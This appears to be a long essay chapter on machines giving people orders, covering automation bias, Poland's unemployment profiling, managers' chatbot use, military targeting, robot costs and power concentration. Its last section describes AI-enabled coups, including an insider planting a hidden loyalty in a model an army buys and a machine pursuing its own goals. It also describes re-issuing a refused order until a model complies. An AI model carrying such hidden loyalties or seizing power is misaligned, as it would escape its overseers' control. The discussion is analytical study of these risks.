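A role that people recognise seems to matter more than an impressive body. In the Manitoba experiments, a humanoid, a disc and a box with lights had roughly similar success in getting people to obey once researchers had put them in charge. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suspected that obedience depends on how much authority people think the machine has. Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) did find, however, that people were more likely to carry out an odd request, such as throwing a book in the bin, when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on video.

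People may be more willing to give up control to a machine they find useful. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) found that a robot could allocate a team's tasks better than a human worker, and that people preferred to let it. They shared a job with the robot and stood to gain from good planning. Saunderson and Nejat's participants, who faced a robot that controlled their rewards, were less receptive.

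Harshness has mixed effects. The World Economic Forum's *Having a 'mean' robot as your boss might improve your performance* (2018) reports an experiment in which 58 adults took the Stroop test, where people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word. They did better with a robot that had been unpleasant to them than with one that had been nice. Feeling watched by something unfriendly may sharpen attention on a short test without making people want to obey it. At the building exit, people who obeyed the guard robot found it less aggressive than those who didn't.

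People can also be led to obey a machine because it sounds certain, even when it is wrong. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to take an AI helper's advice. When the helper also explained how confident it was, the odds that people complied rose by about a third. People were more likely to follow wrong advice when the helper was overconfident than when its confidence matched its accuracy. A firm that wants staff to follow its software without question therefore has some reason to make the software sound certain, and staff who can't check the instructions have no easy way to notice when that certainty is unwarranted.

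Konrad Maj, one of the Polish researchers, told Science in Poland that designers could program robots to warn people that robots make mistakes. In *Beyond Predictions*, people followed correct advice most often when it came from a version of the helper that explained its own strengths and weaknesses. That result might ease an employer's fear that such warnings would lead staff to ignore good instructions as well as bad ones.

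## How a machine's advice turns into a command

Much of the software in offices ranks job applicants, scores benefit claims or suggests whom to promote, and leaves the decision to a person. Yet that person can come to follow the software's recommendations almost always, even though nobody decided to put the software in charge.

### From recommendation to order

Suppose the warehouse in the earlier examples buys a program that recommends which workers should get a written warning for slow work. On Fridays the supervisor reads the list and sends the warnings she agrees with. The list is advice, and she loses nothing by ignoring it.

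After a few months the firm changes the screen to save her time. Warnings now go out at five o'clock unless she unticks a name. She is as free to disagree as before, but if she is too busy to look, the workers on the list get warnings they would not have received earlier.

The firm then starts to worry, reasonably, that supervisors are sparing their friends, so it asks them to write a paragraph justifying each name they untick. This makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, which takes no effort. The explanations also give head office a record of who disagrees and how often. A supervisor who unticks 15% of the names when her colleagues untick 3% gets a phone call. The recommendations then work as commands for her, because departing from them counts against her even when she is right.

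Two other changes take longer. Supervisors who joined after the program arrived have never had to work out whether a slow week was due to idleness or a broken conveyor, so they have less experience to check the list against. And because reviewing the list is quick, the firm gives each supervisor more workers. A supervisor with 120 names and one hour has 30 seconds for each, too little to find out whether the conveyor was down. European data protection guidance, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), requires human oversight to be more than "a token gesture", and a 30-second review can hardly meet that standard.

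The firm had a sensible reason for each change, and it could have made the changes in a different order or stopped halfway. The workers may never learn that the program exists, because the warnings carry the supervisor's name.

Some evidence that people lose skills this way comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

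### When it pays to overrule the machine

A simple model shows why a supervisor might let a recommendation pass even though she thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose she cares only about her own position, and call her estimate of the chance that the machine is wrong p. If she overrides it correctly, she earns credit g. If she overrides it and the machine was right, she gets blame b. If she goes along with it, nothing happens to her either way. Overriding is then worth pg − (1 − p)b to her, which is more than zero only when

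p > b / (b + g)

If the blame for a wrong override equals the credit for a right one, a person overrides the machine whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If the blame is nine times the credit, she overrides only when she thinks the machine is more than 90% likely to be wrong, so she follows it even when she thinks it is 60% likely to be wrong. In 100 cases like that, following the machine produces about 60 mistakes, compared with about 40 if she overrode it every time.

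Blame can easily exceed credit by this much. When a supervisor rightly overrides the machine and spares a worker a warning, nothing happens and nobody thanks her. If she is wrong, there is a record of her rejecting the machine's correct advice.

The model leaves out several things that would change her choice. An employer might also blame her for letting the machine's mistakes through. If that blame is a, the threshold falls to b / (a + b + g). With credit of 1 and both kinds of blame at 9, she overrides once her suspicion passes 47%. The effort of writing a justification raises the threshold. If nobody blames her for the machine's mistakes and that effort cancels out the credit, she gains nothing by overriding, even when she is certain the machine is wrong. She may also care about the worker.

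The model also assumes that her estimate is accurate. People who feel 60% sure that a machine is wrong may be right much less often than that, and an employer who knows this has a good reason to make the machine hard to override.

### Automation bias

A reviewer has to suspect a mistake before overriding it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence or judgement points the other way, often prevents that suspicion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in aviation and monitoring tasks have both overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag (errors of omission) and acted on its incorrect advice (errors of commission). In a 2010 review summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey traced over-reliance to the way people divide their attention. Someone with several jobs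 to do will understandably spend less time on the one that a machine seems to be handling.

The size of the bias varies with the task, the design of the screen and whether people have to answer for the result. Time pressure may matter less than expected. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists who use AI, notes that earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure makes the bias worse. A supervisor with 30 seconds per name can't check much, but hurrying may not make her trust the list more.

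Language models raise a further problem because they can explain any recommendation fluently. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), management consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who did not. Newer models would probably solve that problem, but people can benefit only if they know which problems the newer models get wrong.

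*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as relying on a language model more than its capabilities justify, and argues that it is harder to measure than reliance on older tools. A researcher can count how often people obey a false alarm from a warning light, but someone reading a page of advice may accept the conclusion, reject one of the reasons and never check the rest.

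*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that a machine's explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A chatbot's case for dismissing someone may take a minute to read but a day to check. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation does reduce over-reliance. The supervisor could write down whom she would warn before she opens the list, though this would use up most of the time the firm had hoped to save.

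A firm might instead have a second machine check the first. But *Trusting the Tool* mainly studies language models that use another program to look for security flaws in software, and its subtitle describes their "asymmetric deference" to that program's evidence.

### Poland's job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres had to run every unemployed person through a program that sorted people into three groups. The government introduced it as an advisory tool and left the final decision to the clerks.

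The program only added up points. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, it had 24 questions and gave each answer between 0 and 8 points. A total above 22 put a person in the second group, and a total above 59 in the third. Women got one point for their sex, and anyone who said that they had no chance of finding work and that the job centre should find it for them got 7.

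People in the second group could apply for most kinds of training and subsidised work. The third group, about a third of the unemployed, could get almost none of it but kept free health insurance without having to look for a job. They had no right of appeal, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The labour ministry kept the scoring secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won access to it in court.

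AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that clerks overrode the program in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if anyone later questioned a decision. The Berlin research institute HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. In the model's terms, blame was high and overriding took effort. In addition, 44% of job centres told the government that profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so clerks do not seem to have followed the program because they thought highly of it.

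The low figure exaggerates how obedient the clerks were. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some of them worked around the program without openly correcting it. They could easily have done so by changing what they typed in, because the clerk interviewed the unemployed person and chose which listed answers matched what the person said. For example, if a clerk recorded that a woman with 63 points could find work with some support, she would lose 7 points and move from the third group to the second, and the program would register no override. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) says that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to suit the unemployed person, but that for many others the computer's decision was final.

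Automation bias therefore explains only part of what happened in Poland. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same program, argues that research on over-reliance had focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected the rules and organisations they work under.

The job centres belonged to local government and the ministry had no direct authority over them, but the table of points let it influence which programmes a person in a small town could apply for. Under the four tests, the program was closer to a relay than a delegate, because officials had chosen every value in the table. A clerk could have done the same sum by hand, so advice can become a command without advanced technology.

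The system continued despite the clerks' objections. Poland's human rights commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out in law what data the program could use. The government then abolished the system.

### Managers who ask a chatbot

Many managers say they consult a chatbot about their staff, though few are required to. The available figures come from companies that offer help with CVs, and these companies benefit from striking headlines.

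Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports a June 2025 survey of 1,342 American managers. About six in ten used AI in decisions about the people who report to them. Of those who did, 78% used it for decisions on raises and 64% (about 40% of all managers surveyed) for decisions on dismissals. About one in five managers who used AI let it decide without human input often or all the time. Law and the Workplace's *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), written by employment lawyers, introduces the results with "If a recent survey is to be believed".

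A second survey by Resume Templates, *3 in 5 Managers Use AI To Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026), covered 1,000 managers at larger American firms. Only managers who already used AI in decisions about their staff could take part, so the survey doesn't measure how common the practice is. Of these managers, 59% used AI to help decide on layoffs, and 43% said they had at least occasionally let it make a layoff decision with no human review.

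In the same survey, 91% said they would override a recommendation they disagreed with, but a manager who has not reviewed a decision cannot disagree with it. Among those very confident in the AI's layoff decisions, 80% let it run unsupervised at least occasionally, compared with 3% of those who had no confidence in it.

The model of blame and credit fits these managers less well than it fits Polish clerks, since few employers probably track how often a manager rejects a chatbot's suggestion. Some managers probably trust the chatbot. Others may find it easier to fire someone when they can tell themselves the choice was not theirs, much as people in the die-rolling experiments cheated more when a machine did the reporting.

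IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire'* describes an extreme case. A lawyer at a legal technology start-up said her boss made staff discuss their ideas with the chatbot before they spoke to him, and based hiring and firing decisions solely on his own conversations with it. Employees discovered they could follow those conversations through shared accounts. She said she had three roles and titles while she worked there. The story rests on one unnamed former employee. If it is accurate, ChatGPT had a great deal of influence in a company where it held no post and controlled no money, because the boss chose to turn its advice into orders. His staff could not ignore that advice as easily as they might have ignored the same suggestion from a chatbot of their own.

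### Machines that direct soldiers

Armies have a stronger reason than most employers to act quickly on a machine's plan, because an enemy may act first. The American defence analyst Paul Scharre has argued for "centaur" teams, in which people supply flexible judgement and machines supply speed and precision.

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) predict teams of humans "under the control, supervision, or command of artificial intelligence". They name these teams after the Minotaur, which had a bull's head on a human body. They also dispute the idea that autonomous weapons will replace human soldiers. Their prediction is plausible if software learns to plan a battle before robots learn to search a ruined building, since an army would then have better machines for planning than for fighting on foot.

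A program's advice could become a command in an army by the same steps as in the warehouse. If a planning program usually does better than the army's officers, an officer who rejects its plan and loses soldiers will have to explain why, while one who follows it and loses the same number can point to the program. Few officers would then risk the blame for wrongly overriding it.

On a US Army War College podcast in June 2023, Scharre and Sparrow debated whether humans or machines would be in charge. The case for centaurs is strongest where an enemy deliberately does things the software has never met, because human flexibility is most valuable there. A machine also has no rank, so its plans reach soldiers as an officer's orders, but an officer who approves every plan only passes on the machine's decisions. Soldiers might even follow a machine more readily when its orders come through an officer,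 given that the military cadets in the experiment with radar images kept going much longer for a human coach than for a robot.

The best-known reports of military practice so far concern advice on targets, not orders to troops. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli intelligence officers had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts. If the officer's account is right, the analysts had almost no time to find a reason to reject a name, even though they had the power to do so.

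### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Diella began as an assistant on the government's website for public services. The Greek news site Reporter reported that Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them free of corruption.

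Diella's actual powers seem to be far smaller. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) quotes Rama as saying that the government was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* likewise says procurement will not be left to Diella alone.

In early October 2026, a headline in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) quoted the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, as saying that public procurement would start using AI that autumn. An undated government notice, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, sets the target for autumn of the following year. AI does not appear to have awarded any tenders in the year after the appointment. Diella's public work has mostly been presentation, such as a speech to parliament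 and a video message about a new centralised purchasing system, which 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported.

Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors have pursued people around Diella. El País reports that they accused the deputy prime minister of violating equality in public tenders, and that the Constitutional Court barred her from her duties in February 2026. The prosecutors also put the head and deputy head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest, in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. These are accusations, and as El País describes them, neither case concerns a decision by Diella.

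The Polish program was officially only an adviser but settled almost every case, while Diella has a minister's title and so far seems to settle none. That could change quickly if Diella starts to rank bids. In a country where prosecutors are investigating tenders, an official would need to be extremely sure of himself to overrule the software in favour of another company, because he would look corrupt.

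Pressure on officials not to overrule the software would restrain those who had been bribed, as Rama could argue, but it would also make it harder to correct the software's unintended errors or remove any advantage that someone had built into its criteria. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that AI may centralise power without exposing abuses if those who deploy it lack integrity. Her party's leaders asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or enabled a fraud.

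### When people reject good advice

People also reject machines that perform better than they do. In experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015, participants could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

False alarms are another common cause of what researchers call disuse, as *Trusting the Tool* notes. In 2006 van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right, because such systems flag a lot of trivial risks, but a doctor who ignores every alert will eventually ignore an important one.

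Polish clerks overrode their program in about 1% of cases, and comparing them with the doctors helps to show when people follow a machine and when they dismiss it. A doctor sees many alerts that she judges pointless, can usually dismiss one in a moment, and has the professional standing to do so. The clerks had little time, a supervisor to fear and no obvious way to learn later whether the program had been right about someone. *Stuck on Suggestions* also cites a 1992 finding by Lee and Moray that people tend to go along with automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A new supervisor who has never judged a slow week without the list is therefore likely to follow it, while an experienced one may ignore it even when it is right.

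The obvious remedy for an employer who sees staff ignoring a machine's good advice is to count the departures and make staff justify each one. The telecommunications company whose salespeople only pretended to follow its software went further and fired many of them. Workers' reluctance to take a machine's advice can therefore lead an employer to turn that advice into a command.

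## Whether machines that do the labour still need to direct people

In the workplaces described so far, an employer directs people because they can do something its machines can't do, or can't do as cheaply. A picker gets orders from software because she can pull a bag of crisps out of a crowded shelf. If a robot did the same for less, the firm would have no reason to give her orders, through software or a foreman. The number of people who take orders from machines might therefore rise for some years and then fall, even as the machines keep improving.

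### Software plans before robots can handle things

Such a rise and fall depends on the order in which machines acquire skills. The factory robots of the twentieth century could weld a car frame but could not decide what to weld next, so people programmed every movement. If robots had become dexterous while planning software stayed poor, people would have kept directing machines.

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to expect the opposite when he observed in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. In his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, he explained that people underestimate how hard seeing is because everyone can do it, as can most animals. Reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. He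 estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second, the power of an average supercomputer at the time, just to detect edges and motion as the retina does.

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs described the same gap in 2026 when, according to Mint, he told TIME that AIs "will be bottlenecked by physical labor".

*How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) scored 774 occupations and found that robots could affect physically demanding, low-paid jobs the most, while generative AI mainly affects cognitive and creative ones. A firm can therefore use software to do a supervisor's planning years before it can replace the people she supervises.

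### *Manna*

Marshall Brain told the whole sequence as a story in *Manna* (2003). Manna is a program on a PC at the back of a burger restaurant in North Carolina. It tracks the tills to predict when the bins will fill up, and it speaks to each employee through a headset. It divides cleaning a toilet into steps, such as putting out the wet-floor cone and propping the door open, and the employee says "OK" after each one. The narrator, who is 15, finds the job easier this way, but his father tells him he has become the eyes and hands of a robot.

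In Brain's story, the chain first dismisses more than 3,000 employees, mostly the managers and assistant managers who used to give the orders, and saves nearly $100 million a year. The cooks and cleaners stay. Later versions of Manna dismiss latecomers, time each task against an industry average and share workers' records with other employers, so someone who loses one job can hardly get another. Workers all earn the minimum wage because they have nowhere else to go.

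Then a chip company starts selling a computer-vision module for $8,000. Within two years the restaurant is testing an all-robot staff, and Manna directs the robots instead of people. The program barely has to change, since it already breaks every job into small steps.

So far Brain has been roughly right about the order of events. Software took over much of the supervision in warehouses while people still did the picking, although Amazon kept its low-level managers and gave them a program to follow. He was wrong about what would hold robots back. In *Manna*, hands with fine motor control are easy to build and only vision is missing. Machine vision has since improved a lot, but robots still have trouble using their hands.

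### The price at which a robot replaces a person

An invented example shows when a firm would stop directing people and replace them with robots. Suppose a picker costs a warehouse $24 an hour, including taxes and insurance. A human supervisor adds $4 an hour per picker. Planning software adds 50 cents an hour, whether it directs a person or a robot. A robot lasts 20,000 hours and, on top of its purchase price, costs $5 an hour for electricity, repairs and the people who free it when it gets stuck. It needs three hours to pick what a person picks in one. The table gives the cost of picking what one person picks in an hour.

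| Who plans and who picks | Planning | Picking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human planner, human hands | $4.00 | $24.00 | $28.00 |
| AI planner, human hands | $0.50 | $24.00 | $24.50 |
| AI planner, robot priced at $100,000 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $30.50 |
| AI planner, robot priced at $60,000 | $0.50 | $24.00 | $24.50 |
| AI planner, robot priced at $20,000 | $0.50 | $18.00 | $18.50 |

The firm replaces the supervisor with software straight away. The software then directs people for as long as a robot costs more than $60,000, and below that price the firm saves money by replacing them. If w is the hourly wage, m the robot's hourly running cost, H its working life in hours and k the number of hours it needs to do one hour of a person's work, the firm switches to robots when their price falls below

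H × (w/k − m)

In the example this is 20,000 × (24/3 − 5), or $60,000.

The robot's value to the firm depends heavily on its speed. If it worked as fast as a person, the firm could pay up to $380,000 for it. If it were five times slower, the firm should not take it even for free, because running it would cost $25 for every $24 of a picker's wages.

Planning software also protects the pickers' jobs a little. A warehouse with human supervisors would gain by switching to software and robots once robots cost about $83,000, because it would also save the supervisors' pay. Once software has made the pickers cheaper to direct, the price of robots has to fall to $60,000. Low pay also protects the jobs, since robots would have to cost less than $40,000 if the firm could cut wages to $21. A system that holds wages down, as Manna does, therefore directs people for longer.

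The example leaves out interest and the cost of rebuilding the warehouse around the robots. It also treats picking as a single task, although a real robot will pick boxes quickly and handle loose cables very badly. A firm would probably replace people in some tasks and keep using software to direct them in others.

### Robots in late 2026

The best independent evidence on what robots can do is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), which assessed 14 tasks for the research organisation Epoch AI. Eleven involved handling objects, and only one of those, picking and placing varied items in a warehouse, had reached full commercial use. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, and none had assembled a piece of IKEA furniture on its own. Robots that move around without handling much were further ahead, because a robot can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room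 but not when grasping a glass.

Rivière and Denain thought that robots were held back more by their inability to cope with new objects and places than by their slowness. One robot could turn a key in a lockbox and in a door, but its makers had not shown that it could open any other lock. This inability matters less in a warehouse, where the owner can arrange everything to suit the robot.

Even there, robots depend on people. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows items at close to human speed, calls a person over when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. As firms buy more of these robots, more of the orders workers get may be to handle what a robot could not.

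Humanoid robots have started doing simple factory work. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen in a Chinese wheel-bearing workshop. They succeed more than 98% of the time. They take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15, so they are slightly faster than the robot in the invented example. But after a year they had run for only about 1,000 hours. If the robot in the example ran for 1,000 hours a year and lasted five years, the warehouse could pay no more than $15,000 for it.

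According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, the average humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree cost 166,400 yuan (roughly $23,000) in 2025, down 72% in two years. That is far below $60,000, yet few firms have put such robots to work. The research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60% of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research. The best robot hands now match human hands for dexterity but have much less sense of touch.

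Anthropic compared the costs of robots and people across the American economy. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports that today's robots could technically do 74% of physical work, measured in hours, though mostly in places built around them. Robots would cost less than people for packing by hand ($45,400 a year compared with $49,000), but about four to six times as much for welding, cleaning or washing dishes. Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter* reports that robots compete with people on cost for only about 0.3% of total working time. These figures are rough because Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to help judge what robots can do.

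It is hard to say how long robots will stay so expensive to use. El Español reports that equipment has historically become 3% cheaper each year. If the whole cost of using a robot fell at that rate and wages did not change, a job that costs 3.8 times as much with a robot as with a human worker would take about 44 years to cost the same. Unitree's average prices have fallen much faster, although an average also falls when a company sells more of its smaller models.

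The robot companies' own figures are more hopeful. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports a claim by Figure, an American manufacturer, that its humanoids completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 homes they had not encountered before, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. This is fast progress, but few households would accept a cleaner that failed to finish nearly half its tasks. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, a number hundreds of times smaller than Amazon's American workforce.

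Directing robots is also harder than *Manna* makes it look. Researchers at Anthropic had language models supervise a program that controls a robot's movements, and the robot did worse than when the program ran alone. But the strongest models helped with tasks the program could not do by itself. A person who hears "tidy the back room" can fill in the details, which for now makes people easier to direct than robots.

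AI's ability to handle physical objects could quickly catch up with its ability to plan. Software that could do every kind of remote office work would need to understand space and movement well, and a person who does can usually learn to work an unfamiliar machine within hours. Hindustan Times reports that Astra, an OpenAI language model not designed for robots, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. But better software can't give a robot a sense of touch, and somebody still has to build the robots. In late 2026, it is still cheaper for most manual work to have an AI planner direct a person than a robot.

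### Whether people would stay employed anyway

People might keep their jobs even if machines became better at everything. The argument rests on comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even when one makes every product more efficiently.

In another invented case, an hour of a machine's time can produce either $300 of drug research or 100 packed boxes. A person can pack 20 boxes an hour and can't do the research. The machine could pack those 20 boxes in 12 minutes, but its owner would lose $60 of research. He is better off paying a person to pack them at any wage below $60 an hour, even though she is five times slower.

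We can conclude little about wages from this argument unless machine time stays scarce. Suppose the owner can get as many extra machines as he likes for $10 an hour. He no longer has to give up any research to pack boxes, and the 12 minutes of machine time that replace a person's hour of packing cost him $2. Nobody will then pay a person more than $2 for that hour. She still has a comparative advantage in packing and can find work, but she can't live on the pay. Machines use land and energy too, so their owners may bid up the price of her food and heating.

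Something similar happened to horses when engines became cheap. There were still loads for horses to pull, but the work no longer paid for their feed. RethinkX, a think tank that expects robots to spread very fast, writes that "this time, we humans are the horses". It also claims that humanoid robots are approaching cost parity with human labour across much of the world economy, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 0.3%.

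Before robots become that cheap, a shortage of manual workers could raise their pay. Anthropic has modelled this in scenarios that it says are not forecasts. In the most extreme one, according to Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?*, AI can do nearly all knowledge work without supervision. Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic* reports that wages in cognitive jobs then fall by 11.5%, while other workers' wages rise by 33.6%. If the picker's wage in the warehouse example rose by a third, to $32, the firm could pay up to about $113,000 for a robot instead of $60,000. Higher pay for manual work would therefore give firms a stronger reason to automate it.

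If comparative advantage keeps people employed, machines will probably still direct them, because software would still be the cheaper supervisor. Employers' enjoyment of directing people probably won't save many jobs, since most participants in the experiments on power would give up little money for power.

### Orders that don't concern work

If robots did all the work and nobody had a job, people would still receive orders. A police officer tells a crowd to disperse, a court tells a man to keep away from his former wife, and a health authority tells travellers to stay indoors for ten days. None of these orders requires anyone to work. Authorities issue them because people can harm one another or get in one another's way, even when nobody works.

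An office that pays benefits can also tell people where to live or how often to report, whether or not it expects them to work. The Polish job centres' program, for example, still determined what help people in its third group could get, although they no longer had to look for a job.

*Manna* continues after machines have replaced human workers. The software dismisses the narrator, who by then works in education, and two robots escort him out of the building. They ask whether he has any means of support, cite an ordinance and tell him to board a bus to a windowless dormitory for the unemployed. He may walk outside, but if he goes too far, robots politely tell him to turn round, giving a reason such as a rabid dog ahead. If he refuses, they inject him with something and he wakes up in his room. The robots are still delegates under the four tests, because the rich control the government and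 the robots carry out its rules. As fiction, the story cannot prove what a real government would do, but it shows how commands could continue after the commander had stopped needing anyone's labour.

Cheap robots would remove an employer's reason to direct a picker, but they might make such orders more common by reducing the cost of posting a guard at every doorway. A guard robot needs far less dexterity than a picking robot. It has to move about, recognise people and speak, and moving about is what robots already do best. Most passers-by obeyed the guard robot at the building exit, and a robot that could physically stop people would probably do better. Robots could therefore be giving orders in the street while people still do most of the picking.

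As long as most people obey, an authority needs far fewer robots to give orders than to use force on everyone. One robot can tell a hundred people to go home, but carrying them home would take many robots. An authority with enough robots might lock gates instead of giving orders, but a locked gate also stops the doctor who needs to get through.

A machine that pursued its own goals would be in a similar position. Until it had good robots, it would have a reason to hire and direct people, as Luna does for Andon Labs. After that, it would have little use for people's work, but it might still order them to keep away from its power supply.

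Even so, the end of human labour would remove most of the orders that machines now give. A warehouse picker may get 90 orders an hour, while a law-abiding pedestrian might get one a month. The pedestrian's orders could matter more to her, however, because they concern where she may live and walk. A picker who hates her orders can resign, and her employer must then find someone else to do the work. A pedestrian sent home by a patrol robot can't resign, and the authority behind the robot may not need anything that she could withhold.

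## Who gains power when command is delegated to machines

The owner of a patrol robot may need nothing from the pedestrians it sends home, but rulers with human guards have always needed at least the guards' cooperation. In 1741 the Scottish philosopher David Hume found it surprising that a few people govern the many so easily, since the governed are always stronger. He concluded in *Of the First Principles of Government* that rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". A Roman emperor might force his harmless subjects to obey, he wrote, but had to lead his guards through their beliefs.

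*David Hume*, a synopsis of his political essays, lists the opinions he had in mind, which concern the general advantage of government, the right to power and the right to property. Robot guards don't need to hold any of these opinions. The people who build, repair and supply the robots still need to, but there may be far fewer of them.

In about 1552, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie had drawn a practical conclusion from a similar observation. His discourse on voluntary servitude, available in English as *The Politics of Obedience* (2008), argued that people can bring down a tyrant without violence by refusing to serve him. He thought they seldom do because tyranny rests on a network of people who profit from it: five or six close to the tyrant, 600 under them, and 6,000 more under the 600. According to Liberty Fund's *Étienne de la Boétie*, the essay was too radical to be published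 in his lifetime.

### The chance that nobody refuses

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 workers and each manager directs ten people. It needs 1,000 managers for the workers, 100 for those managers, ten above them and one at the top, or 1,111 in all. The owner gives an unlawful order, and each manager independently refuses with a probability of 1%. The chance that nobody refuses is

0.99^1,111 ≈ 0.000014

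or about 1 in 70,000. On average, 11 managers refuse.

Those refusals would not usually stop the order. It reaches each worker through a chain of four managers, and the chance that all four pass it on is 0.99^4, or 96%. On average, about 9,600 workers would still receive it. The refusals matter mostly because any of the 11 managers could tell a court, a newspaper or her colleagues, so the owner cannot count on secrecy.

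The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because managers share the same training and fear of dismissal, and they watch what others do. In the extreme case, they would all refuse together on 1% of occasions, and on the other 99% nobody would refuse. A ruler can also choose managers for their loyalty. If he reduces each manager's chance of refusing to 1 in 1,600, he has an even chance of meeting no refusal.

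Refusals to obey orders have sometimes, but not always, changed the outcome. In August 1991 members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and the army went in anyway.

Replacing human managers with machines removes these refusals unless somebody builds the machines to refuse. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments on cheating, GPT-4 carried out dishonest requests far more often than human agents did. If an organisation replaces its managers with 1,111 copies of one model, the copies will mostly respond alike to the same order, so the people who train the model largely determine in advance whether the whole organisation will obey.

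This could make refusal more dependable than it is among people, but an owner can repeat an order that a machine has refused. If a model refuses an order nine times in ten and keeps no record of earlier attempts, an owner who gives the order ten times has about a 65% chance that it will comply at least once. A human manager would remember the first attempt and might report it.

### Power for the people who control the machines

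Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a state. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep working, and AI could replace both. A head of government might fill the state with AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. An insider at an AI company might train a hidden loyalty into a model that an army later buys. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone else.

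A model's hidden loyalty to an insider would make the four tests misleading. An army that bought the model would seem to be its principal, since the army sets the goal and can switch the model off. But the insider would be the real principal, and the army might discover this only when the model stopped obeying it.

A coup leader would still need to control buildings and streets, however, and in late 2026 robots are mostly too slow and clumsy to replace soldiers. His rivals would have AI too. Even if software replaced all 1,111 managers in the example, the 10,000 workers could still refuse orders, and if each had a 1% chance of refusing, about 100 would.

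But workers may not know that there is anything to refuse. A manager who plans an unlawful operation has to understand it, while a worker instructed through a headset to take a crate to gate 4 does not. Software that divides a job into small steps, as the program in *Manna* does, can give each person a step that looks innocent. Machines could also help a coup leader without replacing everyone. If software drew up lists of opponents, read their messages and scheduled the patrols, he might need only a few hundred loyal people instead of thousands.

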